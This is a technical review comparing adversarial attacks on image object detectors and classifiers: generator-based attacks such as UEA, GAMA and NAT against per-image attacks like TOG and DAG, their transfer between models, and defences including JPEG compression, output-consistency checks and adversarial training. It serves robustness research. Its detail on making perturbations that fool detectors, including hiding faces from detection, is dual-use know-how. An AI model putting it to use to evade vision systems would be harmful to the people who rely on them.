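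They don't state the image size at which they measured the distortion. Their L2 figure for UEA corresponds to an RMS change of 17 grey levels if the images were 600 by 600 pixels, or 8.4 if they were 300 by 300. The 8.4 is close to the 8.0 in UEA's 2018 version, so they may have measured the distortion before enlarging the images. In that case, resizing would not explain the low SSIM. At either size, UEA's average change is larger than TOG's 5 levels and many times larger than DAG's.

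### The effect of resizing on success

Enlarging the image also weakened UEA's attack. Chow and colleagues tested this by feeding the altered images to Faster R-CNN at six input sizes. They made UEA's perturbations at 300 by 300 pixels and the others at 600 by 600:

| Input size | No attack | UEA | TOG | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 300 | 65.33 | 3.86 | 50.15 | 62.89 | 58.45 |
| 400 × 400 | 67.85 | 11.88 | 29.50 | 59.82 | 54.32 |
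| 500 × 500 | 68.00 | 18.61 | 15.07 | 46.58 | 56.96 |
| 600 × 600 | 67.37 | 18.07 | 2.64 | 2.84 | 4.78 |
| 700 × 700 | 67.91 | 16.32 | 6.84 | 30.96 | 53.21 |
| 800 × 800 | 67.76 | 17.34 | 3.86 | 13.75 | 50.12 |

At 300 by 300 pixels, UEA leaves an mAP of only 3.86, so the generator itself works well against this detector. The main comparison put it at a disadvantage because it used UEA's images at twice their original size and everyone else's at the size they were made for. (DAG's mAP at 600 by 600 is 2.84 in this table but 3.56 in the main comparison, and Chow and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

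A perturbation probably loses strength when the image is resized because the detector's filters have a fixed size in pixels. A pattern that switches between light and dark at every pixel will switch at every second pixel once the image is doubled in width and height, and the 3 by 3 filters in the first layers respond to it differently. Shrinking weakens the perturbation more than enlarging does, because it can erase such a pattern.

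One comparison in the table enlarges images by a third for every attack, either from 300 to 400 pixels or from 600 to 800. The resulting mAP is 3.86 under TOG, 11.88 under UEA, 13.75 under DAG and 50.12 under RAP. UEA is therefore the second most effective attack in this comparison, although its larger perturbation may explain its robustness to resizing.

Chow and colleagues call the per-image attacks more adaptive because they need no additional network and can perturb images of any input size. The restriction on input size comes from UEA's default settings and does not apply to generators in general. Bose and Aarabi's generator works at 600 by 800 pixels, and an attacker could train UEA at 600 by 600. With four times as many pixels, UEA might take around 0.12 seconds per image, still about 13 times faster than TOG.

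### Comparisons with matched budgets

A larger perturbation generally does more damage, whichever method produced it. Suppose attack A reduces a detector's mAP to 30 with changes of up to 4 grey levels and to 5 with changes of up to 8, while attack B reduces it to 20 and 4 at the same limits. B is stronger at both limits, but comparing A at 8 levels with B at 4 would make A look much stronger, with an mAP of 5 against 20.

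In Chow and colleagues' test at 600 by 600 pixels, UEA had the advantage of the largest perturbation but still did the least damage. The unequal distortion therefore does not explain its last place, and a smaller perturbation would probably have made it weaker. The ranking at 300 by 300 is unknown because Chow and colleagues did not make perturbations with TOG, RAP or DAG at that size.

Cilloni and colleagues come closest to comparing attacks at equal distortion. They report the PSNR of several attacks on Faster R-CNN, including their own per-image attack and MI, the generator that Liang and colleagues derived from UEA. The per-image attack takes five gradient steps and sums only the detector outputs above a confidence threshold. At a PSNR of 30 decibels, the per-image attack reduces mAP to 0.056 and MI reduces it to 0.060. This suggests that a generator can nearly match a short per-image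 attack at the same average distortion.

But the scores for UEA, DAG and perhaps MI seem to come from earlier papers, which probably attacked a different Faster R-CNN. Cilloni and colleagues' PSNR for DAG is also doubtful, because 31 decibels implies a change of about 7 grey levels, far more than Xie and colleagues or Chow and colleagues measured.

Mixing sources in this way is risky because the same attack can give very different results in different implementations. Chow and colleagues' TOG cut the mAP of YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone from 54.16 to 3.52 on COCO. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG in another programming framework and attacked the same type of detector, again on COCO with ten steps. They allowed a larger change, 10 grey levels instead of 8, but the mAP fell only from 52.8 to 21.7. The two detectors had different weights, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their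 version may not reproduce the original exactly. The mAP scores after the two attacks differ by 18 points, more than the scores for UEA and TOG in Chow and colleagues' test.

Nguyen and colleagues' own evaluation is much better controlled. It uses the same detector weights and 5,000 images throughout, runs on a single graphics card, gives each attack at most ten steps, and reports time and PSNR. All attacks have a budget of 10 grey levels except two that use visible patches. However, the evaluation includes no generator. Nguyen and colleagues left out many older attacks because the code was outdated or hard to run. They also state that UEA needs more than 30 queries to the victim, which contradicts their classification of it as a one-shot attack.

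Other recent work controls the budget but tests only per-image attacks, at least in its main experiments. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) attacks many detectors with FGSM, PGD and a related iterative method, all with a budget of 8 grey levels and up to 20 steps. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) uses 20 steps of PGD with three different losses. Both measure how robust detectors are, which requires strong attacks but gives little reason to save time. Limited searches found no comparison from 2023 to 2026 that gives a generator and a per-image attack the same budget against the same object detector.

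Doubtful claims persist for lack of new measurements. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023) lists slowness as a main shortcoming of both DAG and UEA, although UEA takes a small fraction of a second in every published timing. The criticism would fit UEA's training, but not the attack itself.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare the attacks on one detector with fixed weights and one input size, using a generator trained at that size. The test images would have to be ones the generator had not seen in training. Every attack would also need the same goal, since making objects vanish and causing any error are different tasks.

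The budget has to apply while the attacks are running, because shrinking a finished UEA perturbation to fit it would favour one of the two attacks. Reducing the perturbation's largest change to 8 grey levels would leave an RMS change of about 1.5, on the 600 by 600 reading, compared with TOG's 5. If it were scaled to match TOG's RMS change instead, its largest change would be about 27 levels, more than three times TOG's. Training the generator with an output layer that limits every change to 8 levels avoids the problem, because the generator can then learn to use the whole allowance, as TOG does.

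One attack may change the image more than another under the same limit, so the test should also report an average distance and a similarity score. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) does something similar for its own attack, reporting three measures of image quality, the mAP and the time per image in a single table. Comparing each attack with random noise of the same size would show how much of the damage depends on the attack.

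Timing must continue until the graphics card has finished, and the results should list generation, detection and training times separately. All attacks should use the same batch size, because a graphics card processes images more efficiently in large batches than one at a time.

The speed and strength of a per-image attack also depend on the number of steps. Testing it after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 steps would show how many it needs to match the generator. In Chow and colleagues' test on a Faster R-CNN, one gradient step took about five times as long as UEA's whole attack, so an attacker with only 0.03 seconds per image has to choose between a generator and a universal perturbation, which is faster still. To justify its extra computation, the generator would have to do more damage than TOG-universal within the same budget.

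## Attacking detectors the generator was not trained on

UEA was the weakest of the four attacks that Chow and colleagues ran against Faster R-CNN, but it becomes the strongest when other detectors process the same altered images. All four attacks used only Faster R-CNN's gradients, so these mAP scores measure transfer:

| Attack | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
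| None | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 |
| UEA | 51.92 | 31.88 | 47.08 | 47.66 |
| TOG | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 |
| RAP | 81.80 | 69.45 | 75.77 | 76.84 |
| DAG | 81.21 | 70.37 | 75.15 | 78.38 |

In the original test by Wei and colleagues, UEA removed 71% of SSD300's mAP and DAG removed about 6%. UEA removed only 38% here, so the size of the effect depends on the particular SSD300 or on other details of the set-up.

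The two groups also disagree about the cause. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the VGG-16 backbone that Faster R-CNN and SSD300 share, whose features UEA corrupts, while Chow and colleagues attribute it to UEA's distortion, which was much higher than that of the other attacks.

### Backbone, distortion and image size

Having the same backbone as the surrogate did not make a victim more vulnerable to UEA in this test. The two SSD models share the surrogate's backbone, and UEA removed 38% of SSD300's mAP and 40% of SSD512's. With YOLOv3, which used different backbones, it removed 38% with Darknet-53 and 56% with MobileNet.

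Chow and colleagues argue against the shared-backbone explanation with results from TOG, their per-image attack, which they optimised against each of five detectors. This table shows the share of mAP that each victim detector lost, calculated from their scores. SSD300, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN all use VGG-16.

| Perturbation made on | YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
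|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 99% | 16% | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 11% | 99% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| SSD300 | 32% | 40% | 99% | 51% | 25% |
| SSD512 | 33% | 36% | 24% | 99% | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 5% | under 1% | 2% | 96% |

The SSD models were good surrogates for every victim detector, while Faster R-CNN was a poor one. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN hardly affected the SSD models, even though the detectors share a backbone, whereas those made on SSD512 reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by almost half. The shared backbone does not explain why the SSD perturbations transferred well, because those made on SSD300 did more damage to YOLOv3 with MobileNet than to Faster R-CNN.

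The size of the distortion alone does not explain the pattern. TOG changes pixel values by about five grey levels on average whichever detector it attacks, yet the damage to other detectors ranges from under 1% to 51%. When TOG attacks Faster R-CNN, its changes are about 25 times as large as DAG's, but they lower the other four detectors' mAP by only 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.5 for DAG. UEA's changes are larger still and may be large enough to disturb any detector.

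Image size also favours UEA. The other detectors presumably use its 300 by 300 images at that size or enlarge them, but they have to shrink the 600 by 600 images from TOG, RAP and DAG. Shrinking TOG's images to 300 by 300 undid most of the attack even on Faster R-CNN itself, which could explain the failure on SSD300. But at 500 by 500, TOG still cut Faster R-CNN's mAP to 15, so shrinking cannot explain the failure on SSD512.

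### A larger test of shared backbones

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the role of shared backbones. To design a defence, the researchers needed to know which models fail together. They attacked six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, which also outline each object, all fine-tuned on the driving dataset BDD100K. For each model, they applied PGD to 1,000 images, with 40 steps and a budget of 16 grey levels.

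The table shows the detectors' mAP under two of these attacks. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, and PVT and Swin-T are transformer backbones.

| Victim | No attack | Attack made on Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Attack made on RetinaNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
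| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 2.63 |
| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 11.5 |

In these tests, the backbone affected how well a perturbation transferred far more than the type of detector did. A perturbation made on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone left RetinaNet with the same backbone at only 2.2 mAP, but left a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone at 17.0. The same perturbation also worked on a segmentation model, Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, lowering its mAP from 19.8 to 1.5.

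Perturbations made on Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a Swin-T backbone, were an exception. They removed 30% of the mAP of Faster R-CNN with Swin-T and slightly more, 32% to 36%, from the four segmentation models with ResNet backbones.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Chow and colleagues. The models in the 2026 test had trained on the same driving scenes, and many probably started from the same ResNet weights, so their features may be unusually alike. The three VGG-16 detectors differed in input size and perhaps in much else. The 2026 test also used twice TOG's budget. Attacks may therefore transfer better between detectors that share backbone weights and training data than between those that share only a backbone architecture. Chen and colleagues did not test a generator, but one that corrupts backbone features should depend on the same similarity between features.

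### Generators trained on classifiers

If transfer depends on features rather than on boxes or proposals, an attacker may not need a detector for training at all. Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, trained generators against surrogate classifiers and tested them on detectors. They compared their own attack, GAMA, with four earlier generators, which differ mainly in the layer of the surrogate they attack:

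- **GAP**, from Poursaeed and colleagues, attacks the final layer and pushes the class predictions away from the original ones.
- **CDA** (2019) also attacks the final layer, but its loss uses the difference between the outputs for the altered and the original image.
- **TAP** (2021) attacks a middle layer and maximises the distance between the two images' features.
- **BIA** (2022) attacks a middle layer too, but minimises the cosine similarity of the features, which depends only on their direction.

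Suppose an image has the features (3, 4) and the altered version has (6, 8). The distance between them is 5, so TAP's loss improves. BIA's loss does not improve, because both vectors point in the same direction and their cosine similarity is still 1. UEA's feature loss pulls the features towards a fixed random target, whereas TAP and BIA only push them away from the original features.

A middle layer may work better because the final layer is specific to one model's classes, while earlier features such as textures are more likely to exist in other networks.

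### How GAMA uses text

GAMA's surrogate is a multi-label classifier, which lists the kinds of object in an image but not their positions. Aich and colleagues add CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns images into vectors and the other turns text into vectors, so that an image and text that match get similar vectors.

Before training, GAMA builds a prompt such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" for every pair of classes that occur together in at least one training image, and stores CLIP's vector for each. One training step then works as follows:

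1. CLIP turns the original image into a vector ρ_img.
2. GAMA takes a random sample of the prompts and selects the one whose vector, ρ_txt, is least similar to ρ_img. For a photograph of a sofa and a bottle, this might be the prompt about a car and a bicycle.
3. The generator alters the image, and a projection limits every change to 10 grey levels.
4. The surrogate processes both images. One of its middle layers gives the vector z for the original and ẑ for the altered image.
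5. The loss compares the four vectors, and its gradient updates only the generator.

The loss has a surrogate term, an image term and a text term:

$$\mathcal L = \cos(z,\hat z)\;-\;\frac1K\|\rho_{\text{img}}-\hat z\|_2^2\;+\;\frac1K\Big(\|\hat z-\rho_{\text{txt}}\|_2^2+\big(\alpha-\|\hat z-z\|_2\big)^+\Big)$$

K = 512 is the length of the vectors, and α = 1 is a margin. The surrogate term, taken from BIA, moves the altered image's features away from the original's. The image term moves them away from CLIP's description of the original image, and the text term moves them towards the unrelated prompt. The hinge at the end adds a penalty when the distance between ẑ and z is less than 1.

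It is not obvious why the CLIP terms should help, because the loss compares each number in the surrogate's vectors with the number at the same position in CLIP's, and nothing has aligned the two networks. For example, the 17th number might respond to stripes in the surrogate and to something unrelated in CLIP. Moving ẑ towards ρ_txt may therefore have little to do with cars or bicycles and may work more like UEA's random target. Replacing the CLIP vectors with random ones would test this.

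The printed weights are also puzzling because they may give CLIP almost no influence on the gradient. Aich and colleagues state that they normalise all vectors first. If this means scaling each vector to length 1, a squared distance cannot exceed 4. The image term then lies between −0.008 and 0, and the text term between 0 and 0.010, while the surrogate term ranges from −1 to 1.

The experiments suggest that the choice of CLIP version has a large effect. With ViT-B/16, the attack lowered a ResNet-152 classifier's score on PASCAL VOC from 83.1 to 45.6. With ViT-B/32, whose vectors have the same length, the score fell only to 70.3. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because five runs with different random seeds gave scores between 45.5 and 50.9. The code probably scales the terms differently from the printed formula.

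GAMA does have a practical advantage over TAP, which requires an attacker to train generators on about five candidate middle layers for each surrogate to find a good one. GAMA simply uses a layer whose output has the same length as CLIP's vectors. Training took about one hour on PASCAL VOC and ten on COCO, using one RTX 3090 graphics card.

### Results on object detectors

Aich and colleagues tested the generators on four COCO detectors: Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both with ResNet-50, and two detection transformers, DETR and Deformable DETR. The table gives the average mAP over the four at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The column headings show the training data and surrogate. Without an attack, the average was 0.594.

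| Generator | VOC, VGG-19 | VOC, ResNet-152 | COCO, VGG-19 | COCO, ResNet-152 | COCO, DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 0.399 | 0.380 | 0.311 | 0.134 | 0.245 |
| CDA | 0.244 | 0.279 | 0.327 | 0.283 | 0.277 |
| TAP | 0.329 | 0.346 | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| BIA | 0.299 | 0.264 | 0.223 | 0.129 | 0.225 |
| GAMA | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.117 | 0.056 |

A classifier can be enough to train an attack against detectors. GAMA has the lowest average in four of the five columns, and TAP beats it in the fifth, with a VGG-19 surrogate trained on COCO. GAMA's lead is large when the training data differ from the victims' data, but it is only 0.012 ahead of BIA with COCO and ResNet-152.

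Attacking a middle layer does not reliably help by itself. CDA, which uses only the final layer, did better than TAP in both VOC columns and better than BIA in one. TAP's average with VGG-19 fell from 0.329 to 0.113 when its training data changed from VOC to COCO. Aich and colleagues suspect that a hand-picked layer suits only some datasets.

The results are also mixed on whether the surrogate should resemble the detector's backbone. GAP and BIA worked best with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a relative of the ResNet-50 in Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, but GAMA worked best with DenseNet-169, from a different family. Training GAMA against all three surrogates at once weakened the attack relative to DenseNet-169 alone, leaving COCO classifiers with an average score of 23.3 instead of 14.3. On handwritten digits, however, Baluja and Fischer found that training against several classifiers seemed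 to improve transfer.

The losses seem high for perturbations of at most 10 grey levels, and resizing may account for part of them. Aich and colleagues resized their training images to 224 by 224 pixels. If they also attacked the test images at that size and then enlarged them, the images would have lost detail even without an attack. In the weakest result, a GAP generator left DETR with a score of 0.363. If all test images went through the same steps, resizing alone cannot have lowered the score below that, and the best GAMA generator lowered it to 0.037.

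The comparison includes no per-image attacks, so it does not test the claim that generators transfer better because they learn from many images at once. Awad and colleagues found that per-image attacks designed for transfer did better than their generator against detectors of AI-generated images.

### Attacking single neurons

In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined how TAP, which they call LTP, affects the layer it attacks, a 512-channel layer in a VGG-16 classifier. The generator strongly disrupted one channel and left about 83% largely unaffected. The most disrupted channels responded to similar circular textures, and the generator added almost the same circular pattern to every image.

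The squared distance in TAP's loss may encourage this. Changing one feature by 10 adds 100 to the squared distance, while changing ten features by 1 each adds only 10. Once a generator can strongly change one sensitive neuron, small changes to the others therefore add little to the distance.

NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron j, and maximises the squared distance between the outputs of that neuron alone. Its steps are:

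1. Train 512 generators, one per neuron, on about 3% of the ImageNet training images. Each takes 15 minutes, or 128 hours in total if they run one after another.
2. Test all of them on another classifier, DenseNet-121, and keep the 40 that transfer best.
3. Train those 40 on the whole training set.

The budget is again 10 grey levels. Nakka and Alahi tested the generators on 41 ImageNet classifiers and measured how often the predicted label changed:

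| Victims | Best earlier generator | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

Much of the gain seems to come from choosing a good neuron. The generator for neuron 241 produced a pattern much like TAP's and was about as strong, fooling ResNet-152 on 66.7% of images, compared with 68.5% for TAP. The generator for neuron 391 reached 94.3%. The neurons were selected using DenseNet-121, which is also one of the 16 convolutional victims, so the selection was not fully independent of the test. This probably made little difference, because selecting the neurons on VGG-16 itself gave 95.6% instead of 96.2% after 40 attempts.

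The results for 10 and 40 attempts count an image as a success if any of its altered versions fools the detector. An attacker has to see the detector's output to know which version that is. Someone who posts a single photograph and hopes no detector will find the face gets only one attempt.

Nakka and Alahi report no results on object detectors. Their loss requires only a backbone, so an attacker could apply the same generators to a detector's input without changing them. The success rate could be lower because detectors are harder to fool than classifiers.

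### Transfer to detection transformers

Detection transformers seem much harder to attack through a surrogate in the comparison that Yahn and colleagues made for AFOG, their white-box attack. Jayasundara and colleagues reprint the scores, which are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The budgets here are in grey levels:

| Attack | Made on | Budget | Iterations | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
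|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| UEA | surrogate | 16 | 50 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| DAG | surrogate | 16 | 50 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| RAD | surrogate | 16 | 10 | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| RAP | surrogate | 16 | 50 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| GALD | surrogate | 16 | 10 | 20.6 | – |
| GHFD | surrogate | 16 | 50 | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| GARSDC | surrogate | 13 | over 3,000 | 6.0 | – |
| AFOG | victim | 8 | 10 | 4.1 | 7.3 |

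The entry for UEA is odd because it lists 50 iterations, while the original generator alters an image in one forward pass and has no fixed budget. The number might refer to training, or the row might describe a version that optimises UEA's losses on each image. In the latter case, the result would be weak evidence of how well a generator transfers.

The DAG entry also seems to describe a modified version of the attack. DAG's original perturbations were extremely faint, and in the test by Chow and colleagues they removed less than 3% of any other detector's mAP. Here DAG removes 32% of DETR's mAP, which suggests much larger perturbations. UEA's usual advantage over DAG also disappears. If both attacks used the full budget of 16 levels, the loss of this advantage supports the view that UEA transferred better in earlier tests because it changed the images more.

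Jayasundara and colleagues see the surrogate scores as consistent with earlier evidence that perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to DETR and its successors. But GAMA's best generator, trained with convolutional classifiers as surrogates, lowered the scores of the two transformers more than those of the two convolutional detectors. DETR lost 94% of its score and Deformable DETR 93%, compared with 87% for Faster R-CNN and 88% for RetinaNet.

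The difference in metrics does not explain the contradiction. An average over stricter IoU thresholds cannot be higher than the score at 0.5, so GAMA's 0.037 on DETR corresponds to at most 3.7 in the table above. That is lower than AFOG's 4.1, even though AFOG used DETR's own gradients. A convolutional surrogate is therefore not always a poor choice against a detection transformer. The original DETR itself passes the image through a convolutional backbone before its transformer layers. The comparison does not show that GAMA is stronger, because GAMA had a slightly larger budget and the two groups may have used different versions of DETR and processed the images differently.

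Transfer between two detection transformers with the same type of backbone is also fairly strong. Jayasundara and colleagues tested AFOG and their own attack on encoder attention between DETR and DINO, both with ResNet-50, at a budget of 8 grey levels:

| Direction | Victim's clean mAP | Under AFOG | Under the attack on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 49.2 | 17.81 | 12.19 |
| DINO to DETR | 42.1 | 13.20 | 12.35 |

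The attack on attention removes 75% of DINO's mAP and 71% of DETR's, with half the budget of most surrogate attacks in the earlier comparison. The two detectors share a backbone type and a general design, so it is unclear which similarity matters more. Testing the perturbations made on DETR-R50 against DINO with a Swin-L backbone, and against Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, would separate the effect of the backbone from that of the design.

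## Defences and how generators fare against them

Bose and Aarabi tested their generator against one defence, JPEG compression, which anyone can apply to an image before running a detector. Researchers have since built more elaborate defences for object detectors but tested them mainly against per-image attacks.

### JPEG compression

JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people see less well.

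Suppose a perturbation adds one wave pattern of strength 16 to a block that doesn't contain it, which is a root-mean-square change of 2 grey levels. With the customary step sizes for brightness, compression has this effect:

| Pattern | Quality | Step size | Strength after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 75 | 6 | 18 |
| Finest | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Coarse | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| Finest | 10 | 255 | 0 |

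Moderate JPEG compression erases fine patterns and keeps coarse ones, while heavy compression erases both. Rounding can also strengthen a perturbation. Suppose a block already contains the finest pattern at strength 20, which quality 75 rounds to 0. Adding a perturbation of strength 16 raises the total to 36, which rounds up to 50, so the perturbation changes the compressed block by 50 instead of 16.

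Bose and Aarabi cite a more general theory that perturbations push an image out of the data manifold and compression brings it back. The data manifold is the small region of the space of possible images that natural images fill. The rounding example suggests that compression at quality 75 brings an image back only for some perturbations.

Compression at quality 75 raised the share of faces that the detector found from 0.5% to 5%, or from 3 to about 30 of 600. At very low quality, the detector found most of the faces again. Much of the generator's perturbation therefore seems to survive moderate compression. Other generators may be less resistant, since compression at the same quality undid much more of Tricker's attack on detectors of AI-generated images.

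The recovery at low quality may not carry over to other tasks either. The test images were crops around a single face. A large face is still recognisable after heavy compression, but a distant pedestrian a few pixels wide may not be.

### Denoising with an autoencoder

An autoencoder, which encodes an image and then reconstructs it, might remove a perturbation if it has learned to reconstruct only clean images. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, from December 2025, tests this with YOLOv5 on 999 COCO images of vehicles. The attack adds Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, and uses neither the detector's gradients nor a generator.

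| Images | mAP | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With noise, then denoised | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The defence recovered about 5% of the lost mAP. It improved detection somewhat at the looser IoU threshold but worsened it at the stricter one, probably because the reconstruction blurs the edges a detector needs to place a box precisely.

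This weak result is unsurprising given the defence's design. The autoencoder halves the image's width and height but stores 32 values at each position, so an image of 400 by 400 pixels, which has 480,000 values, becomes a code of 1.28 million values. The network therefore doesn't have to discard information, and because it was trained only on clean images, it never learned to remove noise. A narrower code or training on noisy images might work better. The study reports no score for clean images after reconstruction, so it's unclear how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

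### Comparing a detector with a segmentation model

A defender can also leave the image alone and raise an alarm if the output looks suspicious. Chen and colleagues (August 2026) run an object detector and an instance segmentation model on the same image and measure how far they agree. Two detections match if they have the same label and their IoU exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. With M matches, the consistency score is

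$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}$$

where the two N are the numbers of objects that each model reports. If the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation model finds 8 and 7 of them match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, of which only 2 match, C falls to 4/48, or 0.08. The defence raises an alarm when C is below a chosen threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models against PGD with a budget of 16 grey levels. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked image has a lower score than a random clean one. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best, which paired Faster R-CNN with Mask R-CNN, both with ResNet-50 backbones. This result is surprising because perturbations transfer easily between these two models, but the false objects they detect differ in type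 and location, so their outputs differ even when the attack damages both.

Fainter perturbations are harder to detect because the two models disagree less. But even perturbations limited to 4 grey levels lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 30.2 to 18.7.

False alarms also matter because the system processes 20 frames per second. At that speed, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean one false alarm every five seconds on average. A comparison with another defence lists a detection rate of 99.9% but not the corresponding false-alarm rate.

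The score C seems poorly suited to detecting attacks that make objects vanish, such as those from Bose and Aarabi's generator. If both models find the same ten pedestrians and an attack hides one from the detector only, C is 18/19, or 0.95. That is above the 0.91 average that Chen and colleagues measured on clean images for one pair of models. If an attack hides every object from both models, C is 0/0 and the defence needs a separate rule. The PGD attack in the experiments raised the detector's whole training loss and produced many false objects, which are much easier to detect with this score.

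A defender can combine the models' outputs instead of looking for disagreement between them. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) reports that adding a segmentation model to an ensemble of three detectors improved mAP under a TOG attack by 5.82%. In one example, an attack on SSD512 hid three people from that detector but only one of them from YOLOv3.

### Adversarial training

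Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, the defender looks for the perturbation that hurts the current detector most and trains the detector to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the detector f, and the loss 𝓛_d sums its class and box errors. The inner maximisation has no exact solution for a neural network, so defenders usually approximate it with PGD.

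*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, in its 2025 version, gives results for three kinds of detector on COCO. FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, and DN-DETR is a successor to DETR. All use ResNet-50. The attack is PGD on the classification loss, with 20 steps and a budget of 4 grey levels. Each cell gives the average precision at an IoU of 0.5, first on clean images and then under attack:

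| Detector | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

For the last column, the backbone had already been adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. This improved both scores for every detector, probably because ImageNet is much larger than the detection datasets and adversarial training needs a lot of data. A newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, raised Faster R-CNN's scores further, to 55.4 and 32.4.

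The loss in clean accuracy is still large. With ResNet-50 and the better recipe, Faster R-CNN loses 12.9 points, about a fifth of its score, on unattacked images. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes balancing robustness against clean accuracy as a central theme of this research.

The loss in clean accuracy is smaller on an easier task. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a Faster R-CNN on faint perturbations of the whole image combined with visible patches on the objects. When the detector only had to find people, its average precision on clean photographs was 95.4, compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector.

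None of these tests included a generator. If the inner maximisation were exact, their absence wouldn't matter for generators with the same budget, because the maximisation already covers their perturbations. But UEA has no hard budget, and its largest changes are far above 4 grey levels, so robustness to changes of 4 levels is weak evidence of robustness to such an attack.

### Generators as a source of training examples

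Adversarial training needs a new perturbation every time the detector sees an image, so fast attacks are useful for it. In the backbone study, Faster R-CNN trained for 24 epochs on the 16,551 images of the PASCAL VOC training set, which required almost 400,000 perturbations. At the speeds Wei and colleagues measured, DAG would take 43 days to produce them and UEA just over an hour. TOG would take a week at the speed Chow and colleagues measured.

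This calculation leaves out the training of the generator, which has to adapt to a detector whose weights change at every step. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) therefore update both networks together. Their simplest attacker network takes only the image, and a stronger version also takes the classifier's gradient. They argue that one shared network can learn structures common to many perturbations, whereas PGD starts from scratch on each image. They report better robustness than PGD training with less computation, but their results are for classifiers on CIFAR's small images, not for object detectors.

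FreeAT, an adversarial training method for detectors, has since removed much of the generator's speed advantage. It computes the gradients for the pixels and the detector's weights in the same backward pass, and reuses the perturbation over several passes on the same images. According to Li, Zhu and colleagues, adversarial training then takes about as much computation as ordinary training. To improve on this, a generator would have to produce better training examples, not just produce them with less computation.

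A defender could save more time by training the generator once and then freezing it, but this removes the maximisation from the objective. The detector then trains against only one perturbation per image. Suppose a toy detector computes a score from two pixels with weights (3, 1), and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 1. A frozen generator always adds (−1, −1), which lowers the score by 4. Retraining might change the weights to (3, −3), so that this perturbation has no effect. But a per-image attack on the new weights would add (−1, 1) and lower the score by 6, which is more than any attack could have achieved before retraining.

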